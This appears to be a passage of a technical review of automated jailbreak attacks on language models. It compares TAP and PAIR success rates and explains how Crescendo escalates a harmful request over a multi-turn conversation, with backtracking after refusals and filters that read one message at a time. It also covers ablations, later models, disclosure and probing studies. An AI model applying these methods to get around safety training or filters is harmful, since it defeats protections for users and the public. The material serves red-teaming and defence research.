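The observed averages were far lower, below 30 queries per goal for seven of the nine targets. Early success explains part of the difference, since a run that succeeds in the second round sends at most 20 prompts. But it can't explain the result for Llama-2, where TAP failed on 48 of 50 goals and still averaged only 66.4 queries. Even if the two successful runs had sent no queries, the failed runs would have averaged about 69, a fifth of the possible 340. The topic check must have removed most of the candidates, and may have ended some trees early by leaving them with no prompts.

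These counts cover only queries to the target. The attacker model still has to generate each discarded prompt and the evaluator still has to evaluate it, so pruning reduces total computation less than it reduces queries.

### Results on 50 goals

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR on the same 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset. They used Vicuna-13B as the attacker for both methods and GPT-4 to classify which replies were jailbreaks. They published the first results in December 2023 and added results for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

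| Target | TAP: goals jailbroken | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: goals jailbroken | PAIR: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
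| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

TAP did better on every target, and on most of them it also used fewer queries. But the budgets were unequal. PAIR ran with the 20 streams of three rounds that its designers then recommended, which capped it at 60 queries, while TAP could send several hundred. The difference matters most for Claude 3 Opus, where TAP's average number of queries was nearly twice PAIR's maximum, so some of the gap between TAP's 60% and PAIR's 24% must come from the extra queries rather than a better search. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, TAP's lower average weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a low average can include a few long searches that PAIR's limit would have cut short.

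Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. TAP still had a higher success rate than PAIR on GPT-4 (74% against 60%), GPT-4o (88% against 62%) and Claude 3 Opus (42% against 22%). On GPT-4 Turbo, its lead was 40 points under GPT-4's labels but 18 under human labels, partly because the automatic judge had missed some of PAIR's successes.

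To check that they had not tuned TAP to the original 50 goals, the researchers had a model without safety training write variants of them, and kept 123. With GPT-4 as the target, TAP succeeded on 89% of the variants and PAIR on 60%, almost the same rates as on the original goals. This rules out tuning to particular requests, but the variants closely resemble the originals, so the test does not show how TAP performs on other kinds of requests.

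### Why the PAIR figures differ from the original ones

Chao and colleagues first tested PAIR with the same 50 goals, attacker, judge and budget. They reported a 62% success rate on GPT-4 with an average of 16.6 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues' rerun had a similar success rate, 60%, but averaged 39.6 queries, more than twice as many.

Most of the difference in queries comes from the way the two papers calculate the average. Chao and colleagues averaged over successful goals only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failed goals, on which PAIR uses all 60 queries. Converting the original figure to the second method gives

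$$0.62 \times 16.6 + 0.38 \times 60 \approx 33.1,$$

which accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap. Averaging over all goals is the more useful method for someone planning to run the attack on new goals, because they will not know in advance which ones will fail.

PAIR's entry for Gemini Pro does not fit this rule. If 19% of the goals failed after 60 queries each, the failures alone would add 11.4 queries to the average, but the table gives 11.3 for successes and failures together. The 11.3 may be an average over successes only, so it is poor evidence that PAIR was more efficient than TAP on that model.

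PAIR's success rates also differed between the two papers, falling from 100% to 94% on Vicuna, from 10% to 0% on Llama-2 and from 60% to 56% on GPT-3.5, and rising from 72% to 86% on PaLM-2. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that randomness in the attacker and changes to the commercial models over time are responsible. Changes of up to 14 points between runs of the same attack are a reason to be cautious about small differences between attacks. Chao and colleagues later reported 48% for GPT-4, but they used different goals, a different attacker and a different judge.

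### Which parts of TAP matter

Mehrotra and colleagues removed or changed parts of TAP and ran each version on the 50 goals with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Goals jailbroken | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Yes-or-no scores | 86% | 23.4 |
| Simpler attacker instructions | 82% | 35.0 |
| PAIR, for comparison | 44% | 47.1 |

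Without the topic check, TAP sent about two and a half times as many queries and succeeded less often, even though the target received every prompt the attacker wrote. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the limit on width. TAP keeps only ten nodes each round, so off-topic prompts can push out on-topic ones. The 12-point drop amounts to six goals in a single run, so the evidence that the check saves queries is much stronger than the evidence that it raises success.

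Removing branching had the largest effect. A single chain makes far fewer attempts than a tree, so the researchers ran this version 40 times per goal and counted a goal as achieved if any run succeeded. It still achieved 24 of the 50 goals, compared with 42 for full TAP.

However, the query count suggests that this was not a fair test of branching. Forty repetitions of up to ten rounds allow 400 queries per goal, but the average was 33.1. Even if the successful goals had used no queries, the failed ones would have averaged only 64, or 1.6 per repetition, so most chains must have stopped almost immediately. The topic check is the likely reason, because a chain with one new prompt per round ends when that prompt is deleted, while a tree with four can lose three and continue. The drop from 84% to 48% is therefore probably due both to the loss of variety and to the strict filter ending single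 chains early.

Comparing PAIR with the version of TAP that has no topic check avoids this problem, because neither filters its prompts before sending them. PAIR succeeded on 44% of goals with an average of 47.1 queries, and this version of TAP succeeded on 72% with 55.4. TAP could also search deeper and had a higher query limit, so not all of the 28-point difference is due to branching, but the average query counts are close enough to suggest that branching helped.

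In the version with yes-or-no scores, a "yes" ends the run, so every prompt still in the tree has scored "no". TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so step 4 keeps ten arbitrary prompts instead of the ten best. The success rate was still 86%, compared with 84% for the full scale. At least in this experiment, choosing the highest-scoring failures gave no measurable benefit, and step 4 mainly kept the tree from growing exponentially. Similarly, Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge hardly changed how many goals PAIR's attacker could achieve.

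The evaluator needs to recognise success accurately. When Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 4%, with an average of 4.4 queries. GPT-3.5 kept declaring success when there was none. These false positives hurt TAP much more than poor rankings do because they end the search.

Removing the detailed examples and the written assessment of the last failure from the attacker's instructions lowered TAP's success rate only slightly. With the simpler instructions, TAP reached 82% but needed about 50% more queries. In PAIR's ablation on Vicuna, removing the examples alone lowered success by 17 points. The two tests used different targets, but a broader search may compensate for weaker instructions because it gives the attacker more chances to find a good prompt by itself.

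### TAP on models from 2025 and 2026

TAP remains a standard test, and the open-source testing tool garak includes it with the original defaults of $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$ but newer attacker and evaluator models. Its success rates on recent targets are much lower than those from 2023 and 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted TAP to prompt injection, a different task from jailbreaking. The best version had a 4.7% success rate against GPT-5, although it compromised 30% of the combinations of task and planted instruction.

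Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports the largest recent test of TAP as a jailbreak. Franco ran a small tree, with $b = 3$, $w = 4$ and $d = 3$, on 7,826 harmful requests. Counted as before, this allows at most $3 + 9 + 12 = 24$ queries per request. Under Franco's four-of-five judge rule, the success rates were 8.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1.

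Those figures make the ordering of the three models look more certain than it is. Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can't count as harmful. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco also attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, so its higher rate may be partly due to a stronger attacker.

PAIR ran in the same campaign with up to 96 queries per request, four times TAP's limit, but covered only some of the requests. Its overall success rate on Opus 4.8 was 7.7%, slightly lower than TAP's. It did better than TAP on cybersecurity requests (18.5% against 11.4%) but worse on criminal and economic ones (4.8% against 11.5%). On Fable 5, PAIR fully covered three categories in which either attack succeeded on more than 1% of requests, and it did better than TAP in all three.

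TAP therefore achieved similar results with a much smaller query limit, but Franco's data do not reproduce TAP's large lead in success rate in the original paper. PAIR may even have been at a disadvantage on Opus 4.8. The program stopped a run as soon as its own scorer reported success, and the judges later rejected 84.5% of PAIR's reported successes and 45.6% of TAP's. Many PAIR runs must have ended on a false success with queries unused.

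In Franco's count by round, about half of TAP's successes came in the first round (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1), so neither the history nor the selection of survivors can have contributed to them. The rest came after at least one round of feedback, but, as with PAIR, a fresh set of opening prompts might also have achieved some of those goals.

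## Crescendo: escalating step by step within one conversation

Every prompt that PAIR or TAP sends contains the whole request, so the target can recognise the goal each time. Crescendo spreads the request over a conversation, so no single message has to state the goal, and most of the restricted material comes from the target's own replies.

### The strategy

The attacker opens with a harmless, fairly abstract question related to the goal, and the target answers it normally. The attacker then picks something from that answer and asks for a little more, such as further detail on one item or the same material in another form. The attacker does the same with each new reply until one contains what they wanted. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

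Suppose an attacker wants a certain kind of document about a topic $X$. The first message asks about $X$ in general, and the target lists several points. The second asks the target to expand on one of them, by number. The third asks it to turn the expansion into a document, and the fourth asks for a change of style. The last three messages are hard to understand without the target's replies, because they refer to "that" or "the second one" instead of naming the content. If the result falls short, the attacker can repeat the last step as often as necessary.

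Crescendo is based on the idea that language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. Russinovich and colleagues tested this by measuring word probabilities in an open model.

The three Microsoft researchers who developed Crescendo describe its messages as completely innocuous in one part of their paper and as "primarily benign" in another. The second description is more accurate, since a late message may ask openly for a harsher tone. Even so, a filter that reads one message at a time has little evidence of an attack. According to Microsoft, its standard prompt filters could not detect Crescendo at first because no message was a threat by itself.

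### Attacks carried out by hand

Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo manually. They tried ten goals on seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, with at most four attempts per goal. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of the successes, Gemini produced the text but a separate filter caught it, so they confirmed the result on a version without the filter.

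The researchers backtracked in most Crescendo attempts. When a system refused a message, they used the chat interface's editing feature to reword and resend it. If the interface had no such feature, they started a new conversation.

The attack could continue after it had succeeded. The researchers tailored one finished text to the residents of a particular city, then escalated again in the same chat to add quotations from copyrighted books. They also had ChatGPT and Gemini illustrate finished texts with images that the systems would have refused to make if asked directly.

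These tests show that the strategy can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work for someone else. The attackers had invented the method, chosen the goals and decided what counted as success. Some of the goals were mild, such as a profane rant about inflation or a story containing a knife fight.

### How the automated version works

Crescendomation, a program that automates the attack, needs only a goal and API access to the target. In the original tests, GPT-4 served as both the attacker model and the judge. The attacker's instructions explain the strategy and include examples of successful conversations.

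The program keeps two histories, $H_T$ for the target and $H_A$ for the attacker. Both start empty. Each round then follows these steps:

1. The attacker reads the goal, $H_A$ and the full text of the latest reply. It writes the next question and a short summary of that reply.
2. The program adds the question to both histories and sends $H_T$ to the target, which replies.
3. A refusal judge decides whether the target refused or a content filter intervened. If so, the program deletes the question from $H_T$, adds one to its count of backtracks and goes on to the next round. It can do this at most ten times.
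4. If the target answered, the program adds the reply to $H_T$. The judge scores the reply, and the program adds the score and the attacker's summary to $H_A$.

The summaries keep the attacker's input short as the conversation grows. The attacker needs the full text of only the latest reply, since the next question builds on it.

A Secondary Judge checks the first judge's verdict. When GPT-4 acted as the first judge, it sometimes explained that a reply fulfilled the goal but then marked it as a failure because such content would break safety rules. The Secondary Judge reads the explanation and reverses verdicts that don't follow from it. Russinovich and colleagues report that this removes many false negatives but adds some errors.

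### What each history holds after a refusal

Suppose the target answers question $Q_1$ with $A_1$, refuses $Q_2$ with the message $X_2$, and answers $Q_3$ with $A_3$. The judge gives the two answers scores $E_1$ and $E_3$. According to the algorithm printed in the paper, the histories develop as follows:

| Point in the run | Target's history | Attacker's history | Latest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
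| End of round 1 | $Q_1$, $A_1$ | $Q_1$, $E_1$ | $A_1$ |
| Round 2, before the refusal check | $Q_1$, $A_1$, $Q_2$ | $Q_1$, $E_1$, $Q_2$ | $X_2$ |
| End of round 2, after the backtrack | $Q_1$, $A_1$ | $Q_1$, $E_1$, $Q_2$ | $X_2$ |
| End of round 3 | $Q_1$, $A_1$, $Q_3$, $A_3$ | $Q_1$, $E_1$, $Q_2$, $Q_3$, $E_3$, summary of $X_2$ | $A_3$ |

When the target receives $Q_3$, its input is the same as if the attacker had never asked $Q_2$. The refusal therefore can't make the target more cautious, but the attacker can still use it to choose a different question. Backtracking removes refusals only from the model's input, and the company that runs the model still receives every query.

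The trace also shows a gap in the printed algorithm. The attacker summarizes $A_1$ in round 2, but the algorithm stores a summary only if the round ends without a refusal. The target refuses in round 2, so the summary is lost, and in round 3 the attacker has to continue a conversation about $A_1$ without the answer or a summary of it. In the paper's prose description, the attacker's history keeps every question with a summary of its reply and marks the refused ones. The program that produced the results probably worked this way.

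### How many queries a run can use

In the published algorithm, a backtrack uses up a round. A run of ten rounds therefore sends at most ten queries, and if the target refuses three of them, the final conversation has at most seven turns. The limit of ten backtracks can't affect a run of this length, because the rounds run out first. In a longer run, an eleventh refusal would stay in the target's history.

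In Microsoft's published code, *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*, by contrast, a backtrack does not use up a turn, so the default limits of ten turns and ten backtracks allow up to 20 queries. A researcher who reports "ten turns and ten backtracks" could mean either budget, depending on the implementation.

The code also gives the attacker less information after a refusal. After an answer, the attacker receives the full reply, a score and the reason for the score. After a refusal, it receives only its rejected question and an instruction to try something else. It doesn't see the wording of the refusal, but it keeps its earlier exchanges, so it can still refer to previous answers.

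Microsoft's documentation page *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)* misleadingly states that the tool backtracks the attacker model's memory. The paper's algorithm removes the refused question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's.

### Results on the 50 AdvBench goals

Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendomation on the same 50 AdvBench goals that the first PAIR and TAP experiments used. They ran it ten times per goal, with up to ten rounds per run, and compared it with four other attacks. A run counted as a success if the judge accepted at least one of the target's replies.

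| Attack | GPT-4: average success | GPT-4: goals achieved at least once | Gemini-Pro: average success | Gemini-Pro: goals achieved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

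Chain of Attack has the same figure in both columns because the researchers did not repeat it ten times. They used it as published because its default settings already include parallel runs. Its "at least once" figures therefore look worse than they would have after ten repetitions.

An attack's average success is the share of goals it achieved at least once, multiplied by its average success rate on those goals. On GPT-4, this gives

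$$\text{PAIR: } 0.76 \times 52.6\% \approx 40.0\%, \qquad \text{Crescendo: } 0.98 \times 57.3\% \approx 56.2\%.$$

The two attacks therefore had fairly similar success rates on the goals each achieved at least once. Most of Crescendo's lead came from at least eleven goals that PAIR never achieved in ten runs. These were probably among the harder goals, so the rates of 52.6% and 57.3% may understate Crescendo's advantage on the goals both could achieve. On Gemini-Pro, the main difference was reliability. On the goals each achieved at least once, Crescendo succeeded in 82.6% of runs and PAIR in about 41%.

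The abstract states that Crescendomation achieved "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4". These figures are neither percentage points nor increases over the other attacks. If $c$ is Crescendo's average success rate and $b$ is another attack's, they come from

$$\frac{c-b}{c}, \qquad \frac{56.2-40.0}{56.2} \approx 29\%, \qquad \frac{56.2-22.0}{56.2} \approx 61\%.$$

Crescendo's lead ranges from 16.2 percentage points over PAIR to 34.2 over Chain of Attack. Calculated as increases normally are, as a percentage of the lower figure, Crescendo's success rate would be about 41% higher than PAIR's and 155% higher than Chain of Attack's. For Gemini-Pro, the abstract's "49-71%" likewise expresses the gaps, which are 40.2 to 58.6 points, as a percentage of Crescendo's own rate.

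### How fair the comparison was

PAIR's average success rate of 40% on GPT-4 was well below the rates of about 60% in the earlier tests on the same goals, which had used a single search per goal. The change of judge may explain some of the drop, but the attacker model also changed. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 for every attack that needed an attacker model, to treat the attacks equally. The earlier tests had used Vicuna, which has much lighter safety training.

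Using the same attacker model may have favoured Crescendo. PAIR requires the attacker model to write explicit jailbreaks, which safety training hinders. Crescendo mostly requires ordinary-looking questions, which a safety-trained model is presumably more likely to write. Russinovich and colleagues still note that GPT-4 sometimes resisted generating the attack. They ran PAIR with its default settings and do not report how many queries it used, so the search budgets may also have been unequal.

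Many-shot jailbreaking was at a disadvantage too. Its designers had generated their example dialogues with a private model, so Russinovich and colleagues had to take examples from another dataset and use 100 instead of 128.

The Crescendo paper did not test TAP, so the claim that Crescendo surpassed the best existing attacks does not cover TAP. TAP's 90% success rate on GPT-4 came from one search per goal, with a much higher query limit and a different judge, so comparing it with Crescendo's average can't settle which attack was better.

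### HarmBench and the length of a conversation

A second test used 100 randomly chosen goals from HarmBench, another public benchmark, again with GPT-4 as the target. Crescendo succeeded in 63.2% of runs on average, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 91% of the goals, and many-shot jailbreaking on 70%. The researchers achieved the remaining nine goals by running Crescendo by hand, so a skilled person could still succeed where the program failed.

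Successful conversations were often short. For 15 goals of their own, Russinovich and colleagues report the fewest turns in which Crescendomation succeeded on each of five models:

| Target | Goals achieved, out of 15 | Average of the shortest successes | Longest of the shortest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 | 2.8 turns | 7 turns |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 2.1 turns | 3 turns |
| Gemini-Pro | 15 | 2.5 turns | 4 turns |
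| Llama-2-70B | 13 | 2.2 turns | 4 turns |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 | 3.3 turns | 10 turns |

These are the quickest successes from ten runs, so a typical successful run would have taken longer. Microsoft says the attack usually takes fewer than ten turns.

A single turn was enough in 13 of the 72 successful combinations of goal and model, so those attacks involved no escalation and the attacker had no earlier reply to use. Nine of the 13 involved political or medical misinformation, against which the models seem to have had only weak safeguards. Escalation must have mattered more for goals such as the one on which Claude 3 Opus didn't comply until the tenth turn, although the counts alone can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of repeated attempts.

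### What backtracking contributes

Russinovich and colleagues also ablated backtracking on the same 15 goals, with GPT-4 as the target. They allowed 0, 5 or 10 backtracks, and tried some configurations with 20 rounds instead of 10.

The effect of backtracking depended on the goal. Without it, the attack still achieved one misinformation goal in every run, but an extremist manifesto was difficult to obtain. Extra rounds partly made up for the missing backtracks, and a few goals benefited considerably from longer conversations.

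If the program followed the printed algorithm, this was a good test of whether refusals in the conversation harm the attack. A backtrack uses up a round in that algorithm, so all the ten-round versions had the same maximum number of queries and differed in whether a refusal stayed in the target's history. If backtracks did not use up rounds, as in the published code, the version with ten backtracks could send up to twice as many queries as the version with none, and some of its advantage could come from the extra attempts.

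Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of Crescendo by replacing them with parts from four other multi-turn attacks. Replacing the part that writes the questions lowered success substantially. Changing the rules for rewriting a failed question, or for when to continue or backtrack, had a more moderate effect. Crescendo's success therefore seems to depend mostly on the questions it asks, though backtracking also helps.

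The two best question writers in that experiment, Crescendo's and one other, wrote each question after reading the conversation so far, while the other three planned their questions in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the target's replies may explain why those two did better. But the attacks also differ in their instructions and examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the use of replies. If it did, it would be stronger evidence for response dependence than anything in the PAIR experiments.

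### Crescendo on later models

Zhang and colleagues also ran Crescendo on 21 models, most of them newer than those in the original paper, with a fixed search budget and the same judge throughout. They used 159 HarmBench goals. The share of goals achieved ranged from 21.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 87.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. The results for six of the commercial models were:

| Target | Goals achieved |
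|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

The figures for commercial models may reflect filters around the model as well as its training. None of these models is the latest from its developer, so the table shows how the 2024 attack performed against systems from 2024 and 2025.

A larger budget helped Crescendo very little. Zhang and colleagues tested each attack with a limit of ten exchanges with the target and in its original configuration, which allowed up to 50. On GPT-5, Crescendo achieved 24.8% of goals with the smaller budget and 24.1% with the larger one. It also did slightly better with the smaller budget on GPT-4o. Restarting the attack helped more. When they combined Crescendo's question writer with another attack's control rules and made its output more random, success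 rose quickly over the first few runs, although every run followed the same general strategy. In the original results, too, ten fresh runs achieved far more goals than an average single run.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, used the published tool against two versions of Llama-3-8B, with limits of ten turns and ten backtracks. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs on the ordinary version and 54.2% on one that other researchers had trained further to resist jailbreaks. These averages cover only ten goals, and success on the ordinary version ranged from 23.5% to 100% depending on the goal.

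Those percentages may not be fully reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues planned 20 runs per goal, which should produce multiples of 5%, but almost none of the rates they report are. Some runs must have been left out of the calculation, and the paper does not explain why. The researchers also found that the automatic judge did not always agree with their own definition of success, so for their closer analysis they ran five attacks by hand and checked the outcomes themselves.

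### Disclosure and release

Before publishing, Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their employer, Microsoft. They sent worked examples and the automated tool, offered to help with fixes and waited three months. No company complained or asked for more time, and one worked with them to improve its filters.

The paper appeared on April 2, 2024, according to SC World's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Later that month, Microsoft reported that it had updated the technology behind its Copilot assistants and adapted its input filters to read the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. It also said that Crescendo bypasses a model's content filtering but does not by itself expose other users' data or compromise the system that runs the model.

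Russinovich and colleagues released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit. They argued that developers needed the program itself because a fixed list of conversations would not test a model adequately. Each later question depends on the target's last reply, and although questions recorded with one model often work on others, questions written for the target work better. The researchers also proposed using the tool to generate training data that would make models more resistant.

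PyRIT still includes Crescendo. Microsoft's documentation page *Multi-Turn Attacks*, which has sample runs from June 2026, lists it alongside TAP. The page recommends an attacker model without content moderation, which avoids the refusals GPT-4 sometimes produced in the original experiments.

Russinovich and colleagues presented the paper at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in August 2025. Shortly before, Russinovich and Salem described the work in *Crescendo* (2025), an article for USENIX's online magazine. They called Crescendo a new class of jailbreak, but acknowledged that the attack does not work on systems that keep no conversation history. They urged developers to train models on whole conversations. They had tried Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, two defences that add ethical reminders to each prompt, with only partial success, and wrote that they knew of no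 defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters.

That statement is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's report the year before that applying existing input filters to the whole conversation "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". Russinovich and Salem may have meant defences that reliably stop such attacks, or ones that outside researchers could test. Microsoft's account does not include success rates with and without the new filter, so readers cannot tell how many attacks still got through.

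## Why gradual conversations change a model's answers

The usual explanation of why Crescendo works has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, not only on the latest message.
2. The model's own earlier replies are part of that conversation and influence what it writes next.
3. Safety training mostly covered requests that state a harmful goal openly in a single message.
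4. So a model is less likely to refuse a message that refers back to its earlier replies than one that states the goal.

Models certainly receive the whole conversation with each new message, but the other two premises need evidence.

A model's earlier replies can change its later answers, even on ordinary tasks such as coding and arithmetic. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one replacement improved the result. Some of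 that improvement may come from just running the model again, although a check on one model found a gain beyond this.

The premise about safety training is harder to check, since developers seldom publish their training data. Russinovich and colleagues noted in 2024 that benchmarks tested only single-turn jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues still describe many safety mechanisms as most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and confined to one turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from models that process images as well as text. Models whose safety training used only single-turn examples lost more than 40% on safety in multi-turn tests, while a model trained on conversations did well in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. In that experiment, the weakness seems to come from the training data rather than a general inability to handle conversations.

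### The swear-word experiment

Russinovich and colleagues tested their explanation on Llama-2-70B, whose open weights let them see the probability of each possible next word. They tried to get the model to use a particular swear word.

The first experiment in the Crescendo paper used plain text instead of a chat. It measured how likely the model was to produce a particular swear word after a friendly sentence, and again as angry sentences were added. The probability rose as the text became angrier. This is ordinary next-word prediction. It shows that context affects the model's output, but it doesn't show anything about refusals.

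The main experiment used a short Crescendo conversation with three messages:

- A asks for a short history of English swearing.
- B asks for a short history of one swear word.
- C asks for a paragraph using "it".

A variant of the last message, C′, makes the same request as C but names the word, using a common euphemism. The researchers skipped or replaced messages and estimated how likely the model was to comply with the last one:

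| Messages sent | Estimated compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| Only B | 36.2% |
| A, then B | 99.99% |
| B, then C (without A) | 17.3% |
| A, then B, then C | 99.9% |
| A, then B, then C′ | Below 1% |

These percentages are the probabilities that Llama-2-70B would open its reply with a particular word, not shares of attempts. The model usually opened a refusal with "I" (as in "I cannot") and a compliant reply with "Sure", so the researchers treated the probability of "Sure" as the chance of success and the probability of "I" as the chance of failure.

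This proxy is useful for comparing conversations because it detects small changes without hundreds of sampled replies or a judge, but it doesn't measure the rest of the reply. A reply that opens with "Sure" may still leave out the swear word, and a compliant reply may open with neither of the two words. GCG also assumes that an agreeable opening leads to compliance. The experiment covers only one model, one mild goal and one conversation, so 99.9% is not an estimate of how often Crescendo succeeds.

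The gap between C and C′ is the most informative result. Both requests followed the same two questions, and the model had already written about the word in both cases, so the history alone was not enough to make it comply. The model was also almost certain to answer B after A, even though B names the word with the same euphemism, so naming the word did not by itself cause a refusal. The model refused when a single message both named the word and asked for a text using it, as the premise about explicit requests predicts.

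This fits less well with another claim in the Crescendo paper, that the related content a model generates can "essentially override its safety alignment". If two harmless answers had overridden the safety training, C′ should have worked too. The low figure for B followed by C is harder to interpret, because the answer to B should already contain everything that C refers to. Yet without A, the estimate fell from 99.9% to 17.3%. The general discussion of swearing may have made the whole exchange look more like a question about language.

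Russinovich and colleagues then examined the model's last answer before C. They gave the model only the first sentence of that answer, followed by C, and added the other sentences one at a time. The probability of "Sure" generally rose with each sentence, and the fourth had the largest effect. But the probability still reached 100% by the end when they removed the fourth sentence, and removing other influential sentences made no lasting difference either, so no single sentence was responsible. Only a sentence reminding the reader that the word was controversial lowered the probability, which shows that a model's own text can also push it towards refusing.

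### Related content and the length of the conversation

A long conversation might weaken safety training through its length alone, or the content and order of the messages might matter. The systematization by Li and colleagues compares these two explanations. In one experiment, an attacker either asked directly for the restricted content, repeated the request with small changes after each refusal, or built up to it from harmless related topics. The last two methods produced conversations of similar length.

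| Target | Direct request | Repeated requests | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition helped very little, so length alone cannot explain the success of the gradual approach. But the comparison exaggerates the value of careful ordering, because the repeated requests also left refusals in the conversation, which may have made further refusals more likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites an observational study in which attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal, compared with 54.7% otherwise. Some of that difference must reflect harder requests, but it suggests why Crescendo deletes refused exchanges.

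A second experiment avoids this problem by varying the preliminary questions. Li and colleagues tested seven open models with questions that became steadily more malicious, questions that stayed mild throughout, and questions in random order. Averaged over the models, the success rates were 89%, 77% and 60%. Escalating questions succeeded far more often than mild ones on Llama-3 (82% compared with 46%), but equally often on the two Vicuna models. It seems that related but harmless context is enough against a weakly protected model, while a better protected one requires escalation.

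Some of the advantage of multi-turn attacks may also come from the number of attempts they make. *TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that trying variations of a single-turn attack recovers much of that advantage.

### What changes inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, including two of Crescendo's inventors, looked for the effect in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They used the ordinary and protected versions of Llama-3-8B from their Crescendo tests, both of which represent each token with 4,096 numbers per layer.

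They first collected the representations of replies in 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. For each model, they then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to tell from a token's representation whether it came from a harmless or harmful exchange. On test data from these exchanges, the two probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate.

Next, they took five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded and gave the models the final reply from each with different amounts of the preceding conversation. Write $p_i$ for the user's $i$-th message, $r_i$ for the reply and $n$ for the number of turns. With the last $k$ turns included, the input is

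$$x_k = (p_{n-k+1},\, r_{n-k+1},\, \dots,\, p_n,\, r_n).$$

The probe classified only the tokens of the reply $r_n$. These were the same for every $k$, so any change in their classification came from the text before them.

As the researchers included more turns, the probe classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the largest drop came when they added the second-to-last turn. With the full conversation included, the representations were closer to those of harmless exchanges. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the goal, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose sharply, even though the reply's wording was unchanged.

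Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because each message in a Crescendo attack lacks explicit harmful content, the model represents the exchange as harmless and answers. In their account, each answer adds to the context, but the next message is equally mild, so the representation stays the same. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs to produce the restricted content, but the model still represents it as harmless.

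*GRAF* reports a similar shift for a different attack. It finds that as the conversation gets longer, harmful requests move slightly closer to harmless ones of the same length and structure.

#### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier text

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the Crescendo paper's suggestion that models give particular weight to their own text. They put the whole conversation into a single user message, without the markers that identify the model's replies. The probe's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked, so the text had almost the same effect whether or not it was attributed to the model.

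In another test, the researchers blocked the model's access to its earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping the attack. In others, blocking them had much less effect, and the user's messages probably caused most of the shift. The content of a model's earlier replies therefore contributes to some attacks, but not because the model treats those replies as its own.

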